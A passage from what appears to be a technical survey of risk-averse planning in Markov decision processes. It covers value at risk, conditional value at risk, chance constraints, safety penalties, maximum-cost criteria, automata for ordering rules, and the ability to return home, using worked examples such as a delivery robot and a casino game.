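| Nested threshold probability | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
| True optimum, using past earnings | 0.63 | 8.2 | 785 |

At the lowest threshold, the best policy in the front reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 9 compared with maximizing the mean. Using past earnings reduces it by a further factor of 20, and it also brings the larger improvement at the other two thresholds. The paper attributes this to the high variance of the shop's earnings, which leaves some runs far ahead of the target and others far behind even when they have the same stock. In a second test problem, where rewards were rare, the difference could become insignificant.

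The front barely improved VaR itself. Compared with maximizing the mean, it raised the profit that the shop reaches or exceeds in about 95% of runs from 36 to 37 and left the 90% figure at 40. The method is therefore most useful for thresholds far out in the tail, or when the extended state is too large to compute. If a table of remaining allowances fits in memory, the exact recursion is better.

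## Conditional value at risk: the mean of the worst outcomes

Unlike value at risk (VaR), conditional value at risk (CVaR) depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, because it is the mean of the worst fraction 1 − τ. If an accident costs 1,000 instead of 10, the CVaR of one shortcut at level 0.9 rises from 10 to 1,000. Formally, CVaR averages VaR over all levels from τ upward:

CVaR_τ(C) = (1/(1 − τ)) ∫ VaR_t(C) dt, with t running from τ to 1.

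If C has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of C over the runs where C is at least its VaR. In a finite MDP, many runs can have the same total, and the worst fraction may include only some of them. This happened with two shortcuts at level 0.9, where CVaR was 11. At τ = 0, CVaR is the mean of C, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the worst possible total.

A limit d on CVaR also restricts single runs more than the same limit on the mean. Since costs are never negative, the probability that a run's total is z or more is at most (1 − τ)d/z for any z above d. At level 0.9 this is a tenth of the Markov bound d/z for a limit on the mean, so a limit of 1.5 on CVaR allows a harm of 1,500 in at most one run out of 10,000.

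Bäuerle and Ott minimize "average value at risk", which is another name for CVaR, although they are often cited for value at risk (VaR). An example in their paper shows that minimizing VaR and minimizing CVaR can lead to different actions. One action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the other always costs 0.5. At level 0.5, the gamble has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 2, while the certain cost has a VaR and a CVaR of 0.5. Minimizing VaR therefore selects the gamble, and minimizing CVaR selects the certain cost.

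### Turning the problem into an ordinary MDP

CVaR is not a mean of step costs, so the Bellman recursion does not apply to it directly. Bäuerle and Ott start from a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_τ(C) = min over s of [ s + E[max(C − s, 0)] / (1 − τ) ].

The number s is a threshold, and the expectation is the mean excess over it. Raising s by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term. It also reduces the excess by δ in every run still above s, which lowers the second term by δ × P(C > s)/(1 − τ). The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction 1 − τ of runs exceed s, and it reaches its minimum when s is the VaR. At that point the formula adds the average excess of the worst runs to the VaR, which gives the mean cost of those runs.

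For two shortcuts at level 0.9, the formula gives 20 at both s = 0 and s = 20. At s = 10, only a run with two accidents exceeds the threshold, by 10, so the mean excess is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The formula then gives 10 + 0.1/0.1 = 11, as before.

To find the best policy, the planner has to minimize over both policies and s. The order of the two minimizations does not matter, so the planner can fix s, find the policy with the lowest mean excess, then repeat this for other values of s and keep the best result. For a fixed s, the excess max(C − s, 0) is an increasing convex disutility. As with other disutilities that are not exponential, the state must include a record of past costs.

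Bäuerle and Ott use the extended state (x, s), where s is now the part of the threshold that is still to be used up. After a step with cost c, the remaining threshold is (s − c)/γ, because later costs count for less by a factor of γ. Let Gₜ(x, s) be the lowest mean excess of the costs from time t onward. After the last step, G is −s if s is negative and 0 otherwise. At every earlier step,

Gₜ(x, s) = min over a of γ Σ p(y | x, a) Gₜ₊₁(y, (s − c(x, a, y))/γ).

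This is an ordinary MDP with no running cost, only a terminal cost for the excess. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, each pass of value iteration reduces the largest error by a factor of γ, and some deterministic stationary policy on the extended state is optimal.

The remaining threshold determines how the agent behaves. If it is so large that the remaining costs cannot exceed it, all actions are equally good. Once it reaches zero, every further cost counts in full, so the agent minimizes the expected cost. This corrects a fault of VaR, under which further costs make no difference once a run has exceeded the limit.

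The three-delivery example from the discussion of VaR, in which each detour costs 5 in wear, illustrates the method at level 0.95, starting with s = 10. If a first shortcut goes well, two detours use up the threshold exactly, and the excess is 0. If it ends in an accident, the accident uses up the threshold, and two more shortcuts have the lowest expected cost, 2. The mean excess is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the formula gives 10 + 0.2/0.05 = 14. The CVaR is 15 for three detours and 15.8 for three shortcuts, so the policy that adapts to the first trip is better than both.

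### Searching for the threshold

The outer search over s can stop at a local minimum. For a fixed policy, the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is convex in s, but the best policy changes with s, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. In the three-delivery example, the lowest achievable value is 14 at s = 10, 15.24 at s = 12, and 15 at s = 15, where three detours are best. A search that starts near s = 15 and only accepts lower values stops there and misses the better policy at s = 10.

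Bäuerle and Ott call the computation "quite hard" in practice, since each value of the threshold s requires solving an MDP. They also prove that the function being minimized cannot change faster than a known rate, so a systematic search will find the minimum. For most purposes, checking a grid of thresholds is enough. When s rises, the mean excess can only fall, so the whole expression rises by no more than s does. The value at the first grid point above the best threshold therefore exceeds the minimum by at most the grid spacing. If costs are whole numbers and there is no discounting, checking whole-number thresholds gives the exact answer.

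Some problems don't need the extended state. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves this for an agent that only decides when to stop and receives a reward that depends on the state at that moment. The agent needs to know only the current state and the time, because nothing accumulates along the way and the threshold never changes. By contrast, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) records the accumulated cost and applies the same idea to a wider class of static risk measures. For processes that never end, Xia and Glynn (2022) study a long-run version of CVaR using a local optimality equation.

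Learning from experience is harder than planning because the only signal in the extended MDP is the final charge, which is zero in every run that stays within the threshold. A learner therefore gets little information about which earlier action caused an excess. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) identifies this sparse signal as a practical obstacle and notes that earlier methods often relied on remedies such as capping the rewards or training on a specially designed sequence of risk levels.

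### Replanning and the choice of s

A policy with the lowest CVaR can still include a plainly bad later action. Bäuerle and Ott give a two-step example with γ = 0.4 and τ = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1, where waiting is free and leads with equal probability back to state 1 or to state 2, where each step costs 1. Leaving state 1 costs 0.5 and leads to state 3, where everything is free. If the agent leaves at once, its total is 0.5. If it waits first, its discounted total is 0.4 when it reaches state 2. When it stays in state 1, the total is 0 if it waits again and 0.2 if it leaves. Leaving at the second step is therefore worse than waiting, but both policies have the minimum CVaR of 0.4, because CVaR here averages only the worse half of the runs, which are those that reach state 2.

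Both policies are therefore optimal among those that depend only on the current state and the time. But an agent that has returned to state 1 with one step to go can wait at no cost, and the second policy makes it incur a cost of 0.5. This violates the principle of optimality, which states that every continuation of an optimal policy is optimal. The extra cost doesn't affect the objective because it falls in the better half of the runs. A designer can prevent it by adding a small multiple of the mean cost to the objective, which requires no further extension of the state.

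That repair does not help a robot that replans. Suppose the robot with three deliveries has an accident on its first trip and then minimizes the CVaR of the remaining costs, again at level 0.95. Two detours have a CVaR of 10, compared with 12 for two shortcuts, so the robot abandons its plan and takes the detours. As with VaR, replanning makes the whole policy worse, raising its CVaR from 14 to 20.

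Bäuerle and Ott reply that the inconsistency disappears if the decision-maker expresses risk aversion by fixing s instead of τ. The decision-maker then minimizes the mean excess over s, and at every later time the original plan still minimizes the mean excess over what is left of s. After the accident, the robot's remaining threshold is 0, so it compares expected costs of 2 and 10 and takes the shortcuts as planned. Under some assumptions, the resulting policy also minimizes CVaR at a suitable level. In this example, s = 10 is the right threshold for every level between about 0.79 and 0.96.

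Fixing s also meets Shapiro's 2009 condition that an optimal action should not depend on events that can no longer happen. When s is fixed, only past costs and possible future ones matter, whereas when τ is fixed, the best s depends on the whole model, including branches the run can no longer reach. However, a fixed s no longer corresponds to a guaranteed share of runs. Fixing s suits an operator who knows how much harm the system can absorb, but a regulator who wants to limit the average of the worst 5% of runs still has to set τ.

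### A casino game

Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the effect of τ with a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games. In each game, the gambler can stake any whole amount up to the current capital, and doubles the stake with probability 0.8 or otherwise loses it. The cost is a fixed maximum minus the final capital, so minimizing CVaR means maximizing the mean of the lowest final capitals. They computed optimal policies for twelve values of τ and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table shows the mean of the lowest fraction 1 − τ of final capitals for four of the policies.

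| Policy optimal for | Measured at τ = 0.123 | At τ = 0.492 | At τ = 0.8145 | At τ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.123 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| τ = 0.492 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| τ = 0.8145 | 8.47 | 8.09 | 6.50 | 0.08 |
| τ = 0.975 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At τ = 0.123, the best policy stakes everything in every game. The gambler has about a 33% chance of winning all five games and ending with 160, and otherwise ends with nothing. At τ = 0.975, the best policy is never to bet. In between, the range of final capitals narrows as τ rises, and ruin becomes less likely.

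Even a moderate level rules out staking everything. CVaR leaves out the best fraction τ of runs, which are the ones in which the gambler wins 160. At τ = 0.123, about 20 of the 33 percentage points of winning probability still count. At τ = 0.2845, the next level that Bäuerle and Ott tested, only about 4 do, and staking everything scores 9.13 against 16.72 for the best policy. Never betting, however, means giving up a very favourable game, since staking everything yields about 52 on average. An operator should therefore compare the policies for several levels before choosing one.

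### Tracking a risk level instead

The remaining threshold is measured in units of cost, and its range depends on the problem. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposes tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. The paper motivates this method with a result about modelling errors. Suppose an opponent can multiply the transition probabilities at each step by any factors, as long as the results are still probabilities and the product of the factors along any run is at most 1/(1 − τ). The highest mean cost the opponent can produce then equals the CVaR of the total cost.

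With two shortcuts at level 0.9, the opponent has a budget of 10. If it uses the whole budget on the first shortcut, the accident probability rises from 0.1 to 1 there and stays at 0.1 on the second. The mean cost is then 10 + 1 = 11.

As the opponent spends its budget, the risk level changes. Let ξ_y be the factor for next state y. The level that applies from y onward is

τ_y = 1 − (1 − τ) ξ_y.

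After the first accident in the example, the factor is 10 and the level falls from 0.9 to 0, so only the mean of the remaining cost matters. For a fixed policy, Pflug and Pichler had shown that CVaR can be computed backward in this way. Chow and colleagues added a choice of action at every state and level:

V(x, τ) = min over a of max over ξ of Σ p(y | x, a) ξ_y [ c(x, a, y) + γ V(y, τ_y) ],

where the factors ξ_y lie between 0 and 1/(1 − τ) and satisfy Σ p(y | x, a) ξ_y = 1. To solve the equation, they calculate V at a grid of levels and interpolate between them. They gave explicit error bounds and tested the method on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. One table of values was supposed to provide the optimal policy for every starting state and every level at once. Other researchers adopted the recursion, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

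### The counterexample

In 2023, Hau and colleagues proved that the recursion can give a wrong answer however fine the grid is. Their example needs only one decision. A run starts with equal probability in state A or state B, and τ = 0.5. State B brings a gain of 10, which is a cost of −10. In state A, the agent can choose a safe action with cost 0, or a risky one that costs 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise gains 100. (Adding 100 to every cost would make them all nonnegative and simply raise every CVaR by 100.)

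With the safe action, the worst half of runs are those that start in A, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, 20% of runs cost 50, 50% cost −10 and 30% cost −100. The worst half consists of the 20% that cost 50 and another 30% that cost −10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. The safe action therefore gives the lowest possible CVaR, 0.

In the recursion, the opponent first changes the probability of A from 0.5 to some q between 0 and 1. The level in A is then 1 − q, so only the worst fraction q of outcomes there counts. For q up to 0.4, the risky action's worst outcomes in A all cost 50. For larger q, they include some gains of 100. Combining A and B gives a mean cost of 10q − 10 for the safe action. For the risky action, the mean cost is 60q − 10 up to q = 0.4 and 50 − 90q beyond it.

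| Probability q of state A | Safe action | Risky action | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

In the true problem, the agent must choose an action before the opponent chooses q. The highest value is 0 in the safe action's column and 14 in the risky action's column, so the agent should choose the safe action, which gives a CVaR of 0. The recursion instead chooses the better action separately for each q, and only then lets the opponent pick the worst q. The highest value in the last column is −4, at q = 0.6, so the recursion returns a CVaR of −4, which no policy achieves. Hau and colleagues present the example in terms of rewards, where the recursion returns 4 and the true optimum is 0.

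The original proof assumed that the order of the two choices makes no difference, which is called a saddle-point property. In general, letting the agent respond to q can only lower the reported cost. Any error in the recursion therefore understates the risk, which is worse for safety than overstating it.

The recursion can produce the wrong policy as well as the wrong value. At q = 0.6, the two actions tie, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of the risky action has a CVaR of 14. Careful tie-breaking does not always solve the problem. If state A also offers a coin toss between a cost of 6 and a gain of 20, this third action has the lowest CVaR, −2. But at q = 0.6 its value is −3 and the other two have −4, so the recursion still returns −4 and selects one of the two actions with a higher CVaR.

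Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids this problem because the choices of s and of the policy are both minimizations, as in the valid recursion for VaR. For entropic value at risk, Hau and colleagues found that a published recursion that tracks risk levels gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. They corrected it for fixed policies, but the corrected version still fails when used to choose a policy.

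### Why a fixed policy can still be evaluated

If the policy is fixed in advance, only the opponent has a choice to make, so there is no order of choices to exchange. The highest value in each action's column is that action's true CVaR, which is 0 for the safe action and 14 for the risky one. Pflug and Pichler's result therefore holds, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of it. They suspect that earlier work overlooked the error because the recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy.

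Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that even evaluation can fail if the policy's actions depend on the risk level. One such policy takes the safe action in A for q up to 0.6 and the risky action for larger q. The recursion gives it a value of −4 and passes on q = 0.6, so in actual runs the agent always takes the safe action and its CVaR is 0. The recursion would find this 0 only if the opponent set q = 1. But at q = 1 the policy takes the risky action, which has a mean cost of −40, so the recursion never evaluates the safe action at q = 1.

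Godbout and Durand generalize this by showing that the recursion evaluates a policy correctly if and only if some worst-case reweighting of whole runs can be divided into steps without changing what the policy does. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets this condition. For other policies, the recursion may report a CVaR below the true value.

They also show that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every initial risk level. In a three-action version of the example, the best policies for initial levels of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 all reach the decision state with a risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level therefore cannot match all three. This is a limit of the representation, so a better algorithm for finding such a policy would not help. Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to train a policy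 for one target level, and they leave open whether an exact method of this kind could still track risk levels.

### What remains of the risk-level recursion

The counterexample contradicted optimality claims by Ding and Feinberg, among others. They responded by revising their paper, now called *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022). In the 2025 version, they accept that the recursion gives only a lower bound on the minimal CVaR, and they explain the difference using a game against Nature, the opponent who reweights the transitions. The decision-maker in this game can respond to the current risk level, whereas a policy for the original MDP cannot observe Nature's choices.

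Feinberg and Ding then use the recursion's value as a separate criterion, called dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR). A policy's DCVaR is its highest mean cost against any strategy of Nature that is optimal in the game. They give an algorithm that finds a policy minimizing DCVaR. The criterion is time consistent, and unlike nested CVaR, which keeps the risk level fixed, it changes the risk level with the history of the run. Feinberg and Ding consider DCVaR a more natural objective than static CVaR because Nature's current choice no longer depends on the decision-maker's future actions.

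DCVaR is hard to defend as a measure of harm, because an operator who cares about the worst runs would not accept its ranking in the counterexample. Nature's only optimal choice there is q = 0.6, so the safe and risky actions both have a DCVaR of −4, although the means of their worst halves are 0 and 14. The added coin toss has a DCVaR of −3 and ranks last, even though it has the lowest CVaR of the three.

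The lower bound is more useful as a check on other methods. If a planner finds a policy by some heuristic and computes its true CVaR, the optimum must lie between the recursion's value and that CVaR. If the two are close, the planner can stop searching. For the safe action in the original example, the bounds are −4 and 0, so no policy can improve on it by more than 4.

Godbout and Durand still see a practical advantage in risk levels, because they always lie between 0 and 1, while the accumulated total has no fixed bounds. This advantage is small when costs are bounded. Bäuerle and Ott show that the mean excess is zero once the remaining threshold s is above the highest possible total, and that it changes linearly with s when s is negative. With costs between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, the planner therefore needs a table only for thresholds from 0 to 100.

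That table also covers every risk level, as the risk-level recursion was meant to. The mean excess G does not depend on the level τ, so the planner can compute it once for all thresholds and then look up the best starting threshold s for each level. Bäuerle and Ott did this for the twelve levels in the casino game. In the three-delivery example, the table gives a starting threshold of 5 at level 0.7, 10 at level 0.9 and 15 at level 0.99.

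## Peak costs, forbidden states and the order of events

The mean, entropic risk, value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR) weigh the possible totals differently, but none of them depends on how a total was reached. They therefore cannot distinguish ten scrapes costing 1 each from one collision costing 10. If both outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, all four measures and nested risk equal 10 in both cases.

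Adding up costs trades harm at one time against harm at another at a fixed rate, whatever the order. An operator who thinks collisions are worse can raise their cost, but this only changes the rate. If a scrape costs 1 and a run has 50 steps with at most one scrape in each, a collision cost of 51 makes one certain collision worse than any possible number of scrapes. But a 1% chance of a collision then has an expected cost of only 0.51, so a robot that minimizes expected cost still chooses that risk over a single certain scrape.

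Keeping separate totals for scrapes and collisions, each with its own limit, prevents the planner from trading one for the other and does not enlarge the state. Separate totals do not help with requirements on the whole run, such as never entering a certain state or doing things in a certain order. The planner can often handle these by adding a short record of the past to the state, as it does for budgets and thresholds. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces this technique back to at least 1977.

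### Charging only the first entry

Suppose the robot must stay out of a set U of forbidden states. If it incurs a cost of 1 for every step in U, the mean of C is the expected number of steps in U, not the probability of entering it. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three steps. One policy enters U at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays there. Another enters only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The expected counts are 0.3 and 0.2, so minimising the expected count selects the policy that is twice as likely to enter. A limit on the expected count keeps the probability of entry within the same limit, since the count is at least 1 in every run that enters, but it can exclude good policies.

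Charging the first entry and nothing afterwards gives the right quantity. Let k(x, a) be the probability that action a in state x leads straight into U. A run can enter for the first time at only one step, so the probabilities of first entry at the different steps add up. Hence

P(the run ever enters U) = Σ ρ(x, a) k(x, a),

where ρ counts the expected undiscounted visits before the first entry. The right side is an ordinary expected cost with step cost k, so the linear program for expected-cost limits can cap the probability of entry. (Discounting would make late entries count for less than their probability.)

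Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, derive the corresponding Bellman equation for runs that end on reaching either U or a target set. The lowest probability of reaching U first is

S(x) = min over a of [ k(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) S(y) ],

where the sum covers the states y in neither set. They assume that every run eventually leaves those states. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) uses a similar definition of risk, the probability that a run ends in an error state.

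If entering U ends the run, the state does not have to grow. Otherwise the planner adds one bit, which is 1 until the first entry and 0 afterwards, at most doubling the number of states. The two-delivery example needs this bit. With two shortcuts, counting only the first accident gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the probability of at least one accident, while counting every accident gives 0.2.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu also propose a rule that the planner can check separately in each state. At every step, the chance of entering U must be at most q times the chance of reaching the target. The probability of ever entering U is then at most q/(1 + q). The paper's proof supports this bound but not the converse, stated in a lemma, that every policy meeting the overall limit also obeys the rule. The delivery robot is a counterexample to the converse. The robot cannot reach the end of the run on its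 first trip, so the rule forbids the first shortcut for every q, even if the operator would accept an overall accident probability of 0.19. The rule is easy to compute with but can be far too strict when the target is several steps away.

### What the robot does once safety is lost

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever leaves the safe set. Limiting the probability at each step separately is a much weaker constraint. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% risk, 63% of runs are unsafe at some point.

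Schmid and colleagues solve the joint problem with the bit just described, by giving the planner a bonus λ if the bit is still 1 at the end of the run. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP on the extended state, and a higher λ gives a safer policy. They search for the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval, then mix two deterministic policies to meet the required probability exactly, as with expected-cost limits.

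Once the bit is 0, the bonus can no longer be earned, so the optimal policy only minimizes cost. In one test, a vehicle had to avoid a forbidden area with probability 0.9 while staying close to a given point. If the policy is penalized for every step in the area, the vehicle leaves as fast as possible. Under the optimal policy, the vehicle keeps driving through the area once it has entered, which lowers the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260. For the same reason, the delivery robot under a chance limit took a second shortcut only after an accident.

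Charging for every unsafe step also creates a bad incentive, because a violation near the end incurs few charges. In a second test, a fishery must keep at least 13 units of fish for 100 periods with probability 0.75. The joint policy fishes hard early on and, if the stock looks likely to collapse, tries to catch whatever remains. With a charge for each period below 13, the policy waits until the end and then deliberately crashes the stock. The two policies catch 130 and 122 units, respectively.

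Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour "controversial" and say that their formulation suits tasks that restart many times and in which a constraint no longer matters once it is broken. For example, a drone that has crashed may have nothing left to protect. But a robot that has entered a hospital ward by mistake can still do harm there, so the operator should also limit the expected number of steps it spends in the ward. This limit needs no extra memory, and the linear program on the doubled state can include both limits.

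The optimal policy may even break the constraint to reduce cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, object that an airline has no use for the fuel saved by crashing a plane, so they minimize only the cost of safe runs. Ignoring the cost of unsafe runs would, by itself, reward a policy for making a run unsafe once its cost is high. Their method removes this incentive by also leaving out high-cost safe runs, which then count neither towards the cost nor towards the required probability of safety.

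The planner needs both the cost so far and the safety bit to decide which runs to leave out. In the experiments, tracking both turns a grid of 2,500 positions into 562,500 states. A simulated vehicle had to have a 0.6 probability of reaching a target within 15 steps without hitting an obstacle. The table shows the average cost of failed and successful runs in four environments.

| Environment | Standard policy, failed runs | Standard policy, successful runs | New policy, failed runs | New policy, successful runs |
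|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

The standard policy lowers its cost by staying near the start in many runs, so its failed runs cost little. In the other runs, it takes a cautious route. The new policy attempts the trip and passes closer to the obstacles, so its successful runs have a lower cost than the standard policy's.

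Here, a run fails if the vehicle hits an obstacle or does not arrive in time. The new policy replaces many harmless failures to arrive with collisions, so it is an improvement for an operator who considers both equally bad. An operator who mainly fears collisions should give them a separate limit, and might well prefer the standard policy.

### When a finite penalty is enough

A designer who wants no failures at all may not need a limit or a record of the past. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study the common practice of subtracting a penalty from the reward when a system fails. They assume that the system is deterministic, that it starts where failure is avoidable, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a known number of steps. Under these conditions, if the penalty is above some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure forever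 and earns as much as the best policy that does so.

The proof compares states where failure is still avoidable with doomed states, where it is not. In a doomed state the agent is certain to incur the penalty p within the time bound, so raising p lowers the value of every doomed state as far as necessary. Raising p does not change the value of a policy that never fails, so when p is high enough, entering a doomed state is always worse than staying out. The zero-risk problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP on the states where failure is avoidable.

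The required penalty can be very large, because discounting shrinks it while the system continues to collect rewards. Suppose a robot earns nothing on a shelf but 1 per step while falling off it, with γ = 0.9. If it falls for T steps before it breaks, the penalty must exceed

(γ⁻ᵀ − 1) / (1 − γ).

This is 19 for a fall of 10 steps, about 1,900 for 50 steps and about 376,000 for 100 steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalizing the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable, which here is leaving the shelf.

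The task reward also affects the threshold. In a satellite example with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty works if the only reward is 1 for being at the desired equilibrium. If the designer instead rewards every position near the equilibrium, regardless of speed, the penalty has to be 111.

A similar result holds for finite MDPs with random transitions if some policy never fails from the given start. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and each one that can fail has a positive discounted probability of failure. A large enough penalty therefore makes every policy that can fail worse than the best safe policy. The threshold penalty rises as accidents become rarer. For the delivery robot it is 10 per accident, but it would be a million if a shortcut's accident probability were one in a million instead of 0.1.

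If every policy can fail, no penalty will bring the risk to zero. A very large penalty makes the agent minimize the discounted probability of failure, however much reward this sacrifices, and the agent can do this just by delaying failure. Penalties are also not enough when the designer allows a small positive risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which all policies tie at the only suitable penalty, and multipliers for expected-cost limits have the same problem. Their guarantee also does not cover value functions approximated by neural networks, and in practice a huge penalty can make learning unstable.

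### The largest single cost

Sometimes the worst step in a run matters more than the total cost. Let M be the largest step cost in a run. M is 1 for the ten scrapes and 10 for the collision, so any sensible criterion applied to M distinguishes them.

To plan with M, the planner adds the largest cost so far, m, to the state. After a step with cost c, the new value is max(m, c). Since m is always zero or one of the step costs, it has few possible values. If every step costs 0, 1 or 10, the extended model has at most three times as many states as the original, however long the run is. The number of possible total costs, by contrast, can grow with every step.

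Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, minimize the CVaR of M over a finite horizon. As in the method of Bäuerle and Ott, they fix a threshold s and minimize the mean excess over it. Let Jₜ(x, m) be the lowest mean excess from time t onward. After the last step J is max(m − s, 0), and at every earlier step

Jₜ(x, m) = min over a of Σ p(y | x, a) Jₜ₊₁(y, max(m, c(x, a, y))).

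The lowest CVaR at level τ from a starting state x is then the minimum over s of s + J₀(x, 0)/(1 − τ). In a finite MDP, the planner needs to try only the possible values of m as thresholds, because the best threshold for any policy is the value at risk of M under that policy. The same tables work for every level τ, as with the CVaR of the total. They also show from which starting states the CVaR of M can be kept within a given limit.

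The paper's application is a stormwater system with two tanks and a valve between them. When the water gets too high, it flows into a sewer that also carries waste, and the sewer may overflow into a river or lake. The highest water level determines the fastest outflow, and so the capacity that the downstream pipes need. Building for the worst conceivable storm may be too expensive, so the average peak in, say, the worst 5% of cases is a useful design figure. A sum would be the better measure of the total sewage that reaches the river or lake.

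*CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (Wei, Fauß and Chapman, 2021) extends the method to runs that never end. The optimal policy still depends on the state and the largest cost so far, but no longer on the time, so it takes less memory to store.

The maximum has its own limitation, since a run with ten equal scrapes has the same maximum as a run with one. With two shortcuts, the robot has at least one accident with probability 0.19, so at level 0.8 the CVaR of M is 0.19 × 10/0.2 = 9.5, compared with 10 for the CVaR of the total. At level 0.9, the CVaR of M is 10 with either one shortcut or two. An operator who cares about both the peak and the total has to limit both.

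If even the small extra state is too much, the planner can return to a sum. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bound the CVaR of the maximum by the logarithm of an expected sum. The exponential of the largest cost is one of the terms in the sum of the exponentials of all the step costs, so it cannot exceed that sum. Together with the exponential bound on CVaR from the discussion of value at risk, this gives, for every θ > 0,

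CVaR_τ(M) ≤ (1/θ) ln( E[ Σ exp(θcₜ) ] / (1 − τ) ).

For a fixed θ, the planner can minimize the right side by solving one ordinary MDP with step cost exp(θc), and the same solution works for every τ. For two shortcuts at level 0.9, the bound is 10.7 at θ = 1 and 10.1 at θ = 5, close to the true value of 10. The exchange rate between collisions and scrapes is again fixed, but much steeper. At θ = 1, one collision adds as much to the sum as about 12,800 scrapes.

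### The order of events

Suppose a hospital robot starts in a corridor and must visit a disinfection station before it enters a ward. It can visit the station, return to the corridor, visit the ward and return again, or it can make the two visits in the opposite order. Both runs take the same actions in the same states equally often, so their undiscounted total costs are equal, whatever the step costs are. Discounting can make the totals differ, but only by giving more weight to early costs, so it cannot express the rule in general.

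The planner can add the missing information with a finite automaton, which consists of a few memory states and a rule for moving between them as events occur. Here, three memory states are enough:

| Memory state | At the station | In the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Not disinfected | Change to "disinfected" | Change to "rule broken" |
| Disinfected | No change | No change |
| Rule broken | No change | No change |

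The extended state is the pair (x, q), where x is the robot's state and q is the memory state. When the robot moves to y, the automaton moves to the memory state δ(q, y) given by the table. The transition probabilities stay the same, because q and y determine the new memory state. If the step into "rule broken" costs 1 and all other steps cost nothing, the expected cost is the probability of breaking the rule. All the methods for MDPs then apply to the pairs. To require an event instead of forbidding one, the planner adds a cost of 1 at the end of any run in which the event has not happened.

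Schmid and colleagues (2023) point out that their safety bit is an instance of this construction. The bit is an automaton with two states, "safe so far" and "safety lost". Other researchers use the construction for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or before something else.

As with the bit, a robot that has broken the rule has no further reason to disinfect itself. The designer can prevent this by assigning a cost of 1 to each undisinfected visit to the ward and leaving the memory state at "not disinfected". The expected cost is then the expected number of violations instead of the probability of at least one, and the automaton needs only two states.

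The number of extended states is at most the number of original states times the number of memory states. The number of memory states depends heavily on the requirement. Ten tasks in a fixed order need 11 memory states, one for each number of completed tasks from 0 to 10. If the robot may do the tasks in any order, the automaton has to record which ones are done, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

Tracking several rules at once multiplies the number of states. Five rules like the one for the ward give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so an MDP with 100 states grows to 24,300. If the operator cares only whether the robot breaks any rule, the planner can merge all combinations that contain a violation, which leaves 2⁵ + 1 = 33 combinations.

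A finite automaton can only check rules that need a bounded memory. To check that a robot has never delivered more parcels than it has collected, one must track the number collected minus the number delivered, which may grow without limit in an endless run. If the robot collects or delivers at most one parcel per step and the horizon is T steps, T + 1 values of this difference and one state for a violation are enough.

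## The ability to return: safety as a property of a policy under uncertain dynamics

An automaton can record a robot's history, but some safety requirements concern what the robot can still do. For example, an operator may let a robot go anywhere from which it could get home, whether or not it ever does. Suppose the robot enters a storeroom and stays there until the end of the run. Its states and actions are the same whether or not the door opens from the inside, so any sum of state-action costs is also the same.

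The requirement matters most when the agent does not yet know its surroundings. Learning algorithms usually explore by favouring actions they have rarely tried, and their guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) observes, however, that safe reinforcement learning often has to deal with "fatal states" that the agent can never leave. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, so they require a policy to preserve the ability to return, with a probability that the operator chooses.

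### Return on recall

The agent's knowledge takes the form of a belief β, a probability distribution over possible transition functions P, or worlds. The agent leaves its home state under an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T the operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is some π_r for which

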